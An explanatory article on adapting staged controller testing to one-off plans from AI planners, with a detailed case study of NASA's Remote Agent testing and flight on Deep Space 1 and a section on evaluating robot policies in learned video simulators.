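# Whether staged testing built for fixed controllers works for one-off AI plans

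## How staged testing earns trust in a controller, and what a one-off plan changes

Staged testing is the usual way to bring a new control system into service. Engineers first run the control program against a computer model of the equipment, then on the real processor, then with real wiring and signals, and only later, cautiously, on the equipment itself. Each stage is closer to live operation than the one before and usually costs more per test. Car makers and space agencies use this approach, and regulators have written parts of the sequence into their rules.

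Staged testing was developed for controllers. A controller is a fixed program that maps measurements to commands, and after testing, the same program runs unchanged thousands of times. A planner, which may be a search program, a language model or a robot policy, produces plans. A plan is a specific sequence of actions for one occasion, and many plans are one-off, meaning they are used only once. Test results from yesterday's plan may be weak evidence about today's, and there is seldom time to put today's plan through every stage of testing. This problem predates language models. NASA faced it in 1999 with a planner aboard a spacecraft, and hospital physicists face it with every new radiotherapy patient.

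### The rungs, for one battery controller

*How Do We Know Our System Will Actually Work?*, a tutorial by MathWorks, which sells simulation software, gives the example of a controller that keeps a battery pack at a set temperature by reading the pack's temperature and adjusting the coolant flow.

In the first stage, model-in-the-loop testing, the controller, pack, pump and electrical load exist only as diagrams or equations on a desktop computer. Design faults first show up here, when they are easy to correct. For example, the coolant flow may swing back and forth around the target, or the controller may have no sensible response when the temperature sensor drops out. Arrieta (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of White-box and Black-box Test Case Prioritization Techniques*, notes that engineers keep the numbers from this stage as reference values for the later ones.

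Software-in-the-loop testing replaces the diagram with compiled code, which runs on an ordinary desktop machine with a simulated battery. Arithmetic faults can appear at this stage because design models typically use floating-point numbers, while code for a small embedded chip may use fixed-point numbers. Fixed-point numbers have limited range and precision, so a value that was harmless in the model can overflow or lose digits. *Simulink-Flight Software Bridge for Model Based Testing* (Matta and Carbone, 2026) describes this step for the battery power controller of Gateway, NASA's project for a station in lunar orbit. The compiled flight software ran repeatedly in an emulated Linux environment, starting from different battery charge levels, and exchanged messages with a simulated power system. The team had no access to the physical power hardware.

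Processor-in-the-loop testing runs the code on the kind of chip that will run it in service, while the battery is still simulated. According to Arrieta, the main purpose is to catch faults introduced by the compiler, and many projects skip this stage. It can also expose a chip too slow for the sampling rate the designers assumed. In the MathWorks version, the simulated battery waits for the chip between steps, so the test reveals little about timing. But *Validation and Verification of LADEE Models and Software* describes real-time rigs with inexpensive flight-like processors for a NASA lunar orbiter, which Gundy-Burlet's team found useful for studying timing and the effect of communication delays on control.

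A hardware-in-the-loop test runs real control hardware against a simulated environment. For the battery, the finished control unit sends and receives real electrical signals while a second computer simulates the pack in real time. Engineers can now see late messages, faulty drivers and tasks competing for the same processor. Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) note in *FaultGene* that simulation alone cannot fully capture timing variation, scheduling jitter and faults in embedded computation. On their rig for automated driving, one driving system completed about 97% of overtaking runs when 1% of camera frames went missing, and about 55% when 10% did.

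Skipping an early hardware test can leave defects hidden until late in a project, as happened on the lunar orbiter. The team took a mobile rig to the sites where other groups were building instruments and subsystems, and tested the connections long before assembly. Where the team skipped this visit, Gundy-Burlet reports, critical defects surfaced during spacecraft integration and had to be fixed quickly. NASA's software engineering handbook requires projects to validate software on the target platform or on a high-fidelity simulation, which typically matches the target's processor, timing, memory size and interfaces exactly.

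Shadow mode means running a new system on live inputs and recording its outputs without acting on them. For example, a battery pack in service supplies real temperatures to both the old and the new controller, but only the old one sets the coolant flow. This reveals inputs that nobody thought to simulate, such as a sensor that sticks on cold mornings. Air traffic control centres test equipment similarly, feeding it live radar and flight-plan data without affecting traffic.

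Shadow mode can't show how the new controller's errors would grow from one command to the next, because the pack heats and cools in response to the old controller. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, makes the corresponding distinction for virtual tests. The simulated surroundings respond to the system's actions in a closed-loop test, but not in an open-loop test, such as one that replays recorded traffic.

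In limited live use, the new controller runs only a few packs, perhaps in mild weather and with the old controller ready to take over. Its commands act on a real battery for the first time, so if a pump is weaker than specified, a pack will run hot. Applying a change to a small part of a live system and widening it if nothing fails is called staged release. The lack of this step mattered in the CrowdStrike failure of 2024.

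Regulators ask for a similar sequence for driverless vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN vehicle standards forum adopted rules in June 2026 that require manufacturers to demonstrate safety through simulation, track testing and real-world trials, and then to keep monitoring performance after deployment.

Fidelity increases with each stage of testing. ISO's *Space systems — Simulation requirements for control system* (2021) defines it as the degree to which a model or simulation reproduces the state and behaviour of a real object. Only some of that behaviour matters when deciding whether to proceed. A thermal model of a battery can be excellent without representing the colour of the casing, but it can be useless if it has the coolant's heat capacity wrong, however many other details it reproduces. *System modelling and simulation*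 (2010), from the European space standards body ECSS, lists validity as a separate property, the range over which a model holds, given its assumptions. Under the European Commission's regulation, an assessment of a simulation should likewise establish the limits within which manufacturers may use it as evidence.

### From clean tests to a failure rate

Staged testing earns trust in a controller by letting engineers infer from past runs how it will behave in future ones. They can make this inference because the program they tested is the program that will run, and the conditions it will meet resemble those in the tests. The testing is worth its cost because the controller will run enough times to repay it.

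Engineers do not assume that test results still hold after a system changes, however small the change looks. Arrieta reports that teams repeat their tests several times even at the hardware stage, because someone has changed a task's priority, a communication protocol or an operating system setting.

If the program and the conditions do stay the same, n independent runs without a failure give an upper limit on the failure rate at the 95% confidence level. If the true chance of failure per run is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the limit. For large n it is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting complication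 rates of zero, for series of more than 30 patients.

After 300 clean runs, the battery controller's failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that bound to about 0.1% takes 3,000 clean runs, ten times as many.

The 1% figure is an upper bound, and treating it as an estimate is misleading. Someone who multiplies it by 10,000 future runs will expect 100 failures, although the evidence is equally compatible with none. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that such deliberate caution may backfire when the bound is used in later calculations. They prefer to combine the clean record with other knowledge of the system.

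The rule also requires independent trials and a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* from a statistics textbook specifies. An unchanged controller tested under representative conditions comes close to meeting these requirements. Three hundred runs on the same mild afternoon do not, because they all share the same easy conditions. If engineers retune the controller after run 200, only the 100 clean runs that follow count as evidence for the new version.

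A plan that nobody has executed before has no real trials, so the rule cannot be applied. One successful execution hardly helps. The approximation 3/n fails for such a small n, and the exact formula gives only an upper bound of 95% on the failure rate. That bound is also available only after the plan is finished, when nobody needs it.

### Spreading the cost

Suppose the whole test campaign for the battery controller takes 240 hours. If the controller then runs 10,000 times, the testing averages 240 × 60 / 10,000 = 1.44 minutes per run, a trivial overhead. If the campaign instead tests a plan that will run only once, all 240 hours go toward that single run.

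Those hours support only a modest claim about reliability. Yuan and Kurdahi assume that each hardware-in-the-loop scenario run takes about 12 minutes. At that pace, a 240-hour campaign fits 1,200 runs, and passing all of them would put the failure rate below about 0.25%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 runs without a failure, or 600 hours. If one controller is used 10,000 times, that is 3.6 minutes of testing per use. A one-off plan would need the full 25 days on the rig for a single use, and the situation it was made for will usually have changed by then.

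Pure simulation can also be slow. Arrieta cites two driving studies in which one minute of simulated time took ten minutes to compute, and another in which 20 realistic test cases took about 8.2 hours. At ten minutes per simulated minute, simulating a two-hour plan once would take 20 hours. But simulations can run in parallel on many computers, whereas each additional hardware test needs more time or another rig.

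Testing takes less time per plan when some of it covers parts that many plans share. If the shared parts take T hours to test, N plans use them, and each plan needs another t hours of its own, the testing time per plan is T/N + t. Staged testing works for a controller because t is close to zero. Whether it works for one-off plans depends a good deal on how much of the evidence can come from testing the shared parts.

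### Planner, plan, executor and world model

Suppose a coolant pump in the battery system fails, and a language model writes a forty-step plan for replacing it while the pack keeps powering its load. The steps include reducing the load, switching to the spare pump, and closing two valves. Engineers could then test four different things.

| Object of the test | In the battery example | When the next plan is new |
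|---|---|---|
| Planner | The language model that wrote the sequence | Unchanged until somebody updates it, but it starts from a new request and a new situation |
| Plan | The forty steps | New |
| Executor | The program that carries out the steps and may adjust or stop them | Unchanged, but with an input it has never received |
| World model | The equations for pack, pump and coolant | Unchanged, but possibly in use outside its valid range |

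Some systems separate planning from execution by design. Pecheur's *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* describes NASA's Remote Agent, an AI controller for spacecraft. Its planner worked out task sequences from a model of the spacecraft's resources, and a separate executive received the plan and commanded the spacecraft. In other systems the boundary is harder to find. For example, a robot policy that issues a new motor command many times a second has little separation between planning and execution.

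Tests on similar inputs are a less reliable guide for plans than for sensor readings, even if a plan is treated as just another of the new inputs that controllers receive all the time. The battery controller may never have received a reading of exactly 31.4 degrees, but tests at 31 and 32 are informative because, in a well-behaved controller, a small change in the reading makes a small change in the coolant flow. In contrast, swapping two of the plan's forty steps, so that the valves close before the spare pump starts, may turn a safe plan into one that overheats the pack.

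Testing also covers the unchanged parts less well than the table might suggest. Pecheur contrasts autonomous systems with conventional spacecraft controllers, whose code consists mostly of sequences that human operators start explicitly and testers can exercise one after another. An autonomous system has to respond to any combination of events, sometimes depending on its own history, and the number of cases grows exponentially with the size of the system. A test suite reaches only a small part of them. If several parts of the software run at once, the same input can lead to a different order of execution, so a test that passed once may fail when repeated.

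The world model needs particular care because the planner often writes the plan with the same model that engineers use to simulate it. If that model has the wrong capacity for the spare pump, the simulation will approve the step that the planner got wrong because of that figure. This is a shared error, a mistake present in both the planner and the program that checks its work, so the check cannot reveal it.

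### What repeated simulation of one plan can show

A simulator seems able to supply the missing trials. Nobody can replace the same failed pump 3,000 times, but a computer can simulate that overnight. If every run succeeds, the rule of three gives a failure rate below 0.1%.

That number describes the plan inside the simulator. If the simulator is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output, 3,000 identical runs give no more information than one. So engineers vary the inputs, as Matta and Carbone did with the initial charge of the Gateway batteries. If they draw, for example, the outside temperature, the load and the friction in each valve at random for each run, the runs are independent, and 0.1% is a valid bound on how often the plan fails across the conditions the engineers chose, under the simulator's physics.

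All 3,000 runs share whatever the engineers held constant. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model of the spare pump is wrong in a way that would ruin this plan. The plan's chance of failing in reality is then at most 5% plus the chance that it fails if the model is not wrong in that way. If we accept the 0.1% figure for that second chance, the upper limit is about 5.1%. Another 27,000 clean simulations would lower it to about 5.01%. Only evidence from outside the simulator, such as a measurement of the actual pump, can reduce the 5%.

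The same weakness exists for controllers, but it shrinks with use. Hardware tests, shadow mode and limited live use all produce measurements from real equipment, and engineers can correct the simulator when it disagrees with them. Every later run of that controller then benefits from the corrections. A one-off plan benefits only to the extent that it stays within conditions where someone has already compared the simulator with real equipment.

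### Three ways to respond

People who have to act on new plans can still put each one through some of the test stages by shortening or automating them. In the pump example, they might simulate a few hundred runs and use a checker, a program that accepts or rejects a plan before execution. Pecheur raised the related possibility that a system reconfiguring itself during operation could have the affected parts verified before it commits to the change. He noted that this check has to run on board while the system is working, which can leave it very little time and memory.

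Engineers can also test the planner instead of the plan. They give it 3,000 representative tasks and count how many of the resulting plans fail. They can do this in simulation, on real equipment or in shadow mode, which developers of automated driving also use for planners. By the rule of three, with each plan as a trial, no failures would mean that fewer than about 0.1% of the planner's plans fail on tasks of that kind. That figure describes the planner's average plan, not the specific forty-step plan to be run. The testing effort counts toward T and is spread over every plan that the same version of the planner later writes.

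Or they can rely on protection during execution. The executor compares measurements with the plan's predictions and stops when they diverge. This requires a fallback, a safe action already known to be available if the plan is abandoned. The European Commission's regulation on automated vehicles defines one such action, the minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the vehicle to a stop in a safe condition. For the battery, the fallback might be to disconnect the load and let the pack cool, if the load can do without power and the plan has not yet reached a step that rules this out.

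## Deep Space 1, 1999: testing a planner because its plans could not be tested

In May 1999 NASA put its AI system Remote Agent in control of Deep Space 1, a probe that was testing new technology. Operators normally write each sequence of timed spacecraft commands on the ground and check it before they send it. Remote Agent instead received goals, such as photographing certain asteroids and running the engine for a given share of the week, and worked out the commands on board just before the spacecraft carried them out. Nobody could intervene between the creation of a plan and its execution, so the planner itself needed extensive testing, as Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) explain in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner*.

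### From goals to commands

Besides its planner and executor, Remote Agent had a diagnosis program that inferred from sensor readings which components had failed. At the start, the executor put the spacecraft into an idle state, in which it could stay indefinitely without harm, and requested a plan that would start one to four hours later. Another component selected the goals for the coming period from the mission profile, the list of goals for the whole experiment. The planner then searched for a schedule without conflicts, going back to try another option whenever a choice led to a dead end. It queried other onboard software during the search, for example to find out how long a turn towards an asteroid would take.

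A typical plan had 15 to 25 activities and took 50 to 90 minutes to compute, according to Bernard, Gamble and colleagues in *Remote Agent Experiment DS1 Technology Validation Report*. The executor broke each activity down into commands, sent them and monitored the results. If it could not repair a failure, it abandoned the plan, returned to the idle state and requested a new plan. As a fallback if Remote Agent itself failed, a single command from the ground or from the probe's own fault protection could shut it off.

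Smith and colleagues tested whether the planner failed to find a plan within the time limit, which they called a failure to converge, and whether it produced plans that broke a requirement. Failing to find a plan was usually less serious, since the spacecraft could wait in its idle state, although it would achieve nothing there. An incorrect plan would go straight to the executor.

### Many cheap tests and a few expensive ones

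The team had test platforms at several levels of fidelity. The cheapest resembled the software-in-the-loop stage for the battery controller, and the most expensive were hardware-in-the-loop rigs.

| Platform | What was real | Speed against real time | Formal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIX workstations | Remote Agent's own code | Up to 35 times faster | About 270 planner cases, repeated for six releases |
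| Babybed and Radbed | The real-time operating system and, on the Radbed, the flight processor | 7 times faster on the Babybed | More than 300 tests of the parts and the whole system, repeated for six releases |
| Papabed | Flight processor and flight software | Real time | Six off-nominal scenarios, meaning scenarios with faults |
| Hotbench and DS1 Testbed | Flight computer and spare flight hardware | Real time | Nominal scenarios, plus safety and timing cases |

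The best platforms were scarce because the whole mission shared them, and they were hard to configure. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the team ran only ten tests in four weeks on the Hotbench. At that pace, running every planner case once would have taken about two years.

Running most tests on cheap platforms was reasonable only if the results held on the more realistic ones. Nayak and colleagues argue that they did, because Remote Agent exchanged the same messages with the flight software on every platform and could receive the same range of replies. Only the realism of the replies improved. The argument is strongest for the planner, which took in a problem and returned a plan with almost no dependence on real-time behaviour. It is weaker for the executor, whose tasks ran side by side and had to coordinate from moment to moment.

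The safety tests on the expensive rigs were narrower. Remote Agent could endanger the probe only by using up shared resources or sending improper commands, because one command could shut it off. To test the resource risk, the team made it run a script that consumed memory, processor time and communication capacity. To check for improper commands, engineers responsible for each subsystem reviewed the commands from the nominal scenarios, and software checked them against flight rules, the mission's limits on operating the spacecraft.

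The six Papabed scenarios exposed no bugs. Nayak and colleagues credit the earlier tests on cheap platforms and the developers, who had already fixed many problems while connecting Remote Agent to each new platform. But greater fidelity did expose problems. Of the 580 problem reports that Bernard and colleagues counted over two years, 91 came in the last four months, partly because serious integration with the real flight software had only just begun.

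### Choosing a few hundred cases out of billions

To test the planner, Smith and colleagues described its input as 20 parameters, including the plan's start time, the spacecraft's attitude, the state of the camera switch, the number of asteroids to photograph and the duration of turns. Some parameters had an unlimited range, so a test engineer picked a few values for each. The engineer chose values near a critical boundary when they knew the planner's model well enough to guess where one was, and otherwise chose high, middle and low values.

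Even this reduced list allows about 30 billion combinations, though operating rules excluded some of them. The team used all-pairs selection, in which every pair of values from two different parameters appears in at least one test. Three on/off switches, for example, have eight combinations, but four tests cover all the pairs: all off, and each of the three ways to have exactly two on. The number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters adds only a roughly fixed number of tests. Smith and colleagues note that a few hundred tests can cover a system with eighty or more parameters.

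Each all-pairs test differs from the normal case in many ways at once, so when the planner fails to return a plan, it can be hard to tell which difference caused the failure. The team therefore added all-values tests, which start from a case known to work and change one parameter at a time. If parameter i has vᵢ values, this takes 1 + Σ(vᵢ − 1) cases. The 20 parameters had 73 values in total, which gives 1 + 73 − 20 = 54 cases. The actual suite had 119 all-values cases and 126 all-pairs cases because the team generated separate sets for three operating situations. Another 22 cases tested the interfaces.

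The test cases concentrated on small variations of the two mission profiles the team expected to fly, which lasted 12 hours and six days. They gave good evidence about goals close to those profiles but very little about others. Smith and colleagues considered the risk acceptable for a mission whose goals change slowly and are fixed well before operations.

### A checker with its own requirements

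To decide whether each plan was correct, the team built a checker, which Feather and Smith describe in *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles*. The checker loaded a plan into a database and ran queries against it, which took about two minutes per plan. A typical rule was that when the ion engine is idle between two periods of thrust, the idle period must begin exactly when the first ends and finish exactly when the second begins. Checking such a rule is far easier than planning, because the checker examines one finished schedule while the planner searches among many possible ones.

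More than 200 of the rules came from the planner's own model of the spacecraft. A program translated them into database queries, and people could rerun it whenever the model changed. The queries could reveal a bug that made the search program violate the model, but not an error in the model itself, because the queries would share that error.

To catch errors in the model, the team wrote a small separate set of requirements in formal logic and had spacecraft engineers review English versions of them. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the set could still be incomplete, or that an English version might not match its formula. Feather and Smith describe a related safeguard for when modellers had to split one obvious requirement into several awkward rules because the planner's language was so limited. The database language was more expressive, so Smith could write the original requirement directly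 as a query and check whether plans built from the split rules satisfied it.

The checker needed testing too. Feather inserted errors into good plans to see whether the checker caught them. He also compared the rules the checker had considered with the rules the planner listed as its justification for each activity. If the checker had not considered a listed rule, either the checker or the planner was wrong. Neither test produced a false acceptance rate, but both were designed to find the checker error that matters most, passing an incorrect plan.

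A plan can also pass a rule without testing it. For example, a plan with no thrusting satisfies every rule about thrusting but doesn't show that the planner can follow those rules. The checker therefore reported these trivial passes separately and listed the rules each plan had exercised.

### What the tests found and what they cost

The planner tests and other work during development exposed 193 bugs in the count by Smith and colleagues.

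| Type of bug | Found by all-values tests | Further bugs found by all-pairs tests | Found by interface tests or by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 1 |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 |
| Planning engine | 22 | 5 | 30 |
| Total | 104 | 25 | 64 |

Changing one value at a time revealed most of the incorrect plans. Combinations mattered more for revealing missing plans, probably because the search runs out of time when several constraints interfere with each other. Together the two methods found 88% of the known bugs in these two categories, but only half of those in the interfaces and the engine. The number of undiscovered bugs is unknown.

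Each round of just under 300 cases took 5.6 work-weeks, according to Smith and colleagues. Running the cases and the checker took only 0.1 work-weeks, so faster simulators would have saved almost no time. Updating and debugging the test cases and tools took 3.0, mainly because the planner's inputs and interfaces changed with every release, sometimes without notice. Reviewing results and handling bug reports took most of the rest. A missing plan was particularly slow to diagnose because an analyst had only the record of the search to work from.

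Smith and colleagues admit that they had no objective measure of the reliability they had achieved. They lacked a coverage measure, which divides the possible inputs into groups that should produce similar behaviour and counts how many groups the tests have reached. Programmers often count which lines of code their tests execute, but they learn little about a planner this way, because the same search code runs for almost every problem, while the constraints that come into play and how they interact vary. The engineers could not use the rule of three either, because they had picked cases likely to cause trouble instead of drawing them at random from the problems the planner would face.

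The paper proposes counting which of the model's constraints a test suite has exercised, and in how many different ways. The checker's reports already contained some of the data for this. The paper also suggests testing groups of goals that compete for the same resource, such as power. For wider coverage of goals, it estimates that 140 parameters could describe any mission profile with up to three goals of each type. All-pairs selection would then need an estimated 175 cases with three values per parameter, or 337 with five. Running that many cases would have been practical, but it was unclear how many bugs they would find.

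### Six days become two

In March 1999, about two months before the flight, the managers of Deep Space 1 changed what Remote Agent was allowed to do. They no longer wanted it to switch the camera off, because of concerns about temperature. They also limited engine thrust to about 12 hours instead of four days so that the probe would stay on course for an asteroid encounter in July. The team compressed the six-day scenario to two days.

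The types of goals stayed the same, but the slack between activities disappeared. The planner could usually fit an activity into a gap in the six-day scenario, but in the two-day one it often had to undo earlier choices, and its search sometimes cycled without progress until time ran out. Nayak and colleagues report 22 late change requests for planner problems discovered outside the formal tests. In the vast majority of them, the planner was working correctly but couldn't find a plan in time. Smith and colleagues write that the new profile exposed no new bugs, but elsewhere they describe these new failures to converge. Perhaps they did not count a search that ran out of time as a bug.

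The compressed schedule was only one cause. The tests were designed for turns of at most 20 minutes, but real ones could take over an hour. Another problem depended on the exact combination of three quantities: the time needed to start the engine, the time until the next session of navigation photographs, and the length of the turn to the first asteroid. All-pairs tests cannot reliably find a fault that needs three particular values at once. Someone who had studied the model could have written an equation for the dangerous combinations, but the test generator did not use the model's structure.

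It was too late to build a new test suite around the two-day scenario, so the team redesigned the scenario to avoid the harmful combinations and concentrated its testing on one variable, the time at which the planner might have to restart after a fault. Two days contain 172,800 seconds, each a possible starting time. The engineers used their knowledge of the model to identify 25 boundary times at which the structure of the plan would change. For example, a plan that starts after a photography session ends doesn't need to include it. They then ran 88 cases at, near and between these boundaries.

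The new cases revealed two more bugs. The team also concluded from them that the planner would find no plan for about 0.5% of starting times, roughly 14 minutes out of the two days, and prepared procedures for that case. Testing 88 random starting times without a failure would only have shown that the rate was below about 3.4%. The engineers could make a more precise estimate because they had reason to believe that the planner behaved similarly everywhere between two neighbouring boundaries. Their estimate therefore depends on having found all the boundaries, which they identified by hand.

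### The flight

The original schedule began cautiously with the 12-hour scenario, in which Remote Agent would carry out a plan that was made on the ground and did not use the engine. An unrelated fault on the probe on 6 May used up that time, and preparations for the asteroid took another week. The managers decided to go directly to the two-day scenario, which Nayak and colleagues regard as a sign of confidence in the ground tests. The decision also removed a stage of limited live use, in which the executor would have worked on the real spacecraft for half a day before any planning on board.

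The experiment began on Monday 17 May. Soon afterwards, a graph on the ground showed the planner's search backtracking much more often than it had in a rehearsal the day before, under seemingly identical conditions. The planner still produced a correct plan. The team later traced the difference to a file of asteroid targets that was not the same on the spacecraft as on the Papabed, so the planner had solved a problem that nobody had tested.

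Bernard and colleagues argue that this did not matter much because the team had tested how the planner handled each photograph separately, even if it had never tested that combination. The argument is fair when goals have little effect on one another. But the failures in the two-day scenario came from familiar goals that interfered with each other once they were closer together. Remote Agent also made only a handful of plans during the flight, too few to settle the matter.

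The failure was in the executor. Around seven on Tuesday morning, controllers noticed that Remote Agent had not turned off the engine as planned. The spacecraft was healthy, but the plan had stopped executing. The controllers used the executor's low-level commands to gather information, then ended the run with about 70% of the experiment's objectives complete.

The cause was a timing fault between two tasks in the executor, which Havelund, Lowry and colleagues reconstruct in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. One task checked a counter for new messages and, if there were none, went to sleep until the next one arrived. If a message arrived in the brief interval between the check and the sleep, the task missed it. The other task would not send another message until it received a reply, so both waited forever (a deadlock). The remedy is to make the check and the start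 of the wait a single step that nothing can interrupt.

The two tasks had passed through this interval safely thousands of times on the ground, and the fault had not appeared in more than 300 hours of system testing. Under the rule of three, that record would be reassuring only if timing in flight resembled timing on the ground. Havelund and colleagues note that the order in which tasks run is highly sensitive to the operating system and to what else the computer is doing. Repeated tests on the same rigs therefore mostly reproduced the same timings.

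A method for finding such faults already existed. In 1997 Havelund's group had examined part of the executor with a model checker, a program that explores every order in which tasks can take turns. It found five errors, one with exactly the same pattern as the later deadlock. But the deadlock was in a different part of the code, which the programmers wrote after the study ended. The analysis had also been laborious, taking 12 person-weeks just to build a simplified model of the program.

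After the failure in flight, the same group tried to find the fault over a weekend without being told where it was. Some members read the code and selected about 700 suspicious lines, and others built a small model from them. By Sunday the model checker had found the deadlock. The trial was only partly blind, because the group knew that the failure involved two processes exchanging signals, and several members recognised the pattern from 1997. Still, it suggests that a few days of analysis can find a timing fault that hundreds of hours of ordinary testing have missed, provided someone knows roughly where to look.

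### A new scenario accepted and a patch refused

By late Tuesday afternoon the team had identified the fault and soon had a software patch for it. The engineers also designed a six-hour scenario to cover the remaining 30% of the objectives, with engine thrust, three simulated faults and one plan directly following another. They tested the scenario and the patch together on the Papabed overnight, in about ten hours. On Wednesday Deep Space 1's managers accepted the scenario but refused the patch because it had not been tested enough.

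The patch and the new scenario were equally new and had been through the same night of tests. But the new scenario gave different goals to software that had already been through months of testing, so much of the evidence from those months still applied. The patch, like a retuning of the battery controller, would have changed the tested software itself.

Remote Agent's own change board had been reasoning this way for months. From January 1999 the team had to justify every code change to the board, which rejected 18 of 66 requests, including six of the last ten. Full retesting was becoming impossible as the flight approached, so the board often preferred to leave a known bug in place and restrict the scenario to avoid triggering it. Bernard and colleagues describe the same choice for the planner's model of the spacecraft. Small edits could have unexpected effects elsewhere in the model, so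 the team sometimes wrote an operating rule to avoid a problem instead of correcting the model.

For one-off plans, this means that a new plan from an unchanged planner can deserve more trust than an old plan from a planner that someone has just improved. The two-day scenario shows the limit of this argument. The planner's code stayed the same, but the new goals lay outside the conditions the tests had covered, so some of the old evidence no longer applied. Before engineers rely on a planner's record, they need to know whether the current problem resembles the ones it was tested on. Without a coverage measure, they had to use their judgement.

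The managers flew the unpatched software partly because experience on the ground suggested that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur within six hours. This was a weak reason, because the same experience had failed to predict the first deadlock, which appeared in less than a day of flight. Better protection came from the run's short length, the ability to shut off Remote Agent with one command, and a procedure the team had prepared for completing most of the objectives if the deadlock recurred.

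The six-hour scenario ran on Friday 21 May. This time a message about the engine's state was lost before it reached Remote Agent, so the software's record of that state became incorrect. The error proved harmless, and the experiment met its remaining objectives.

Bernard and colleagues concluded that the testing had focused too much on the model of this spacecraft and too little on the general programs underneath, especially the executor. Those programs would stay the same from one mission to the next. A thorough formal analysis of them would be expensive, but many missions could share the cost.

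### Measuring coverage since 1999

Later researchers have developed some of the coverage measures that Smith and colleagues lacked. In *Testing Planning Domains (without Model Checkers)*, Raimondi, Pecheur and Brat (2007) write a mission's flight rules in a formal language for statements about time. For each condition in a rule, they derive test cases in which that condition decides whether the rule holds. Each case becomes an extra goal for the planner, which has to find a plan that produces the desired situation. Their later work, *PDVer, a Tool to Verify PDDL Planning Domains*, automates the process for a widely used planning language. The method shows which parts of which rules the tests have covered, but it cannot identify a rule that nobody wrote down or measure how well the tests cover the possible combinations of goals.

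D-VAL, a tool by Shrinah, Long and Eder (2021), proves whether two versions of a planning model can solve exactly the same set of problems. It took less than 43 seconds for every model they examined. If someone tidies up a model and D-VAL confirms that the two versions are equivalent, earlier evidence about which problems have solutions still applies. But equivalent models can differ in how long a search takes, and running out of time was the main problem with Remote Agent's planner in its final months.

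Spacecraft teams have made limited use of formal methods. Chien (2022), in *Formal Methods for Trusted Space Autonomy*, reviewed AI software that had flown in space and found that most verification was still testing and human review. With a few exceptions, the only formal analysis came from tools that scan code for common programming errors. Chien's reasons are that precise specifications take a lot of effort to write and may be wrong, that models of time, geometry and resources quickly become too complex to search exhaustively, and that few engineers have the necessary expertise.

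The planners that followed Remote Agent have also relied on other protections. One ran NASA's Earth Observing One satellite for over a dozen years, until 2017. Before it was used, a safety review studied more than 80 ways that incorrect operation could harm the satellite. Operating procedures, the planner, the executor, the basic flight software and the hardware could each enforce the flight rules, so if a bad plan passed one layer, another might still stop it.

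NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars has a planner that adjusts its schedule when, for example, an activity finishes early or the battery performs differently than expected. Chien reports that the planner's tests included scenarios from about a year of the rover's operations. This addresses one weakness of the 1999 tests, for which engineers had to guess the range of many inputs. The test campaign began in October 2021, according to slides from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL, 2025), and the planner went into regular use two years later. Operators then adopted it in steps, as Waldram (2025) recounts in *Rollout of the Simple Planner*.

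*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 that planner had operated for more than 400 of the mission's plans over more than 700 Martian days. Over 400 plans, a two-year test campaign averages less than two days per plan, and the average falls with each new plan. The benefit of Remote Agent's tests had to come from a single week of flight.

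## Robot policies tested in learned simulators: estimating how often a planner fails

The engineers who tested Remote Agent could not say how often its planner would fail, because they had chosen test cases likely to cause trouble. Developers of robot policies try to measure a policy's failure rate by counting failures over many sampled tasks. A robot policy is a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the banana in the bowl", into motor commands. It is a planner that makes each plan while carrying it out.

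Real trials are slow because someone has to supervise the robot and put the objects back after each attempt. Most studies report success rates from only 20 to 40 trials, as Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. Even 20 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of almost 14%. Some developers have therefore turned to learned simulators, which are neural networks that predict how a scene will change as a robot moves. A learned simulator can start from a photograph of the scene, whereas a conventional simulator calculates movement from the laws of physics and needs someone to model every object first.

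### Eight policies inside a video generator

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, tested eight versions of a Google DeepMind policy this way and repeated the tests on real robots. The policy, Gemini Robotics On-Device, controls a two-armed robot and outputs one second of movement at a time, in 50 steps. The simulator was Google's video generator Veo 2, which the team had trained further on recordings of robots. It generated the video that the robot's four cameras would record, given a first image and the policy's intended movements. The policy then chose its next movements based on the generated images, so the test was closed-loop.

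The tests covered five tasks, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typos or were in a different language. Each simulated attempt lasted eight seconds, and people watched the videos to judge whether it had succeeded. For comparison, the team ran more than 1,600 real trials, including later tests under changed conditions.

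The simulator ranked the eight policies accurately, and their simulated and real success rates lay close to a straight line. But the simulated rates were lower than the real ones, so taking them literally would overestimate how often the policies fail. Some faults the team describes may contribute to this. The simulator had trouble with contact between the gripper and small objects, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere while the robot was handling another. Even the real success rates describe only the mix of scenes and instructions the team designed, which may differ from what a particular user would ask for.

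The team then edited the starting images to add a coloured cloth or a soft toy, or to replace the object the robot had to pick up, and rebuilt the edited scenes with real props. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra toys would reduce success the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object the most. Predicted and real success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 across the conditions, where 1 means all the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and a value near 0 means there is no linear relationship. The predicted order was also nearly right, with a ranking error of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 that counts a mistake more heavily when the real success rates are far apart.

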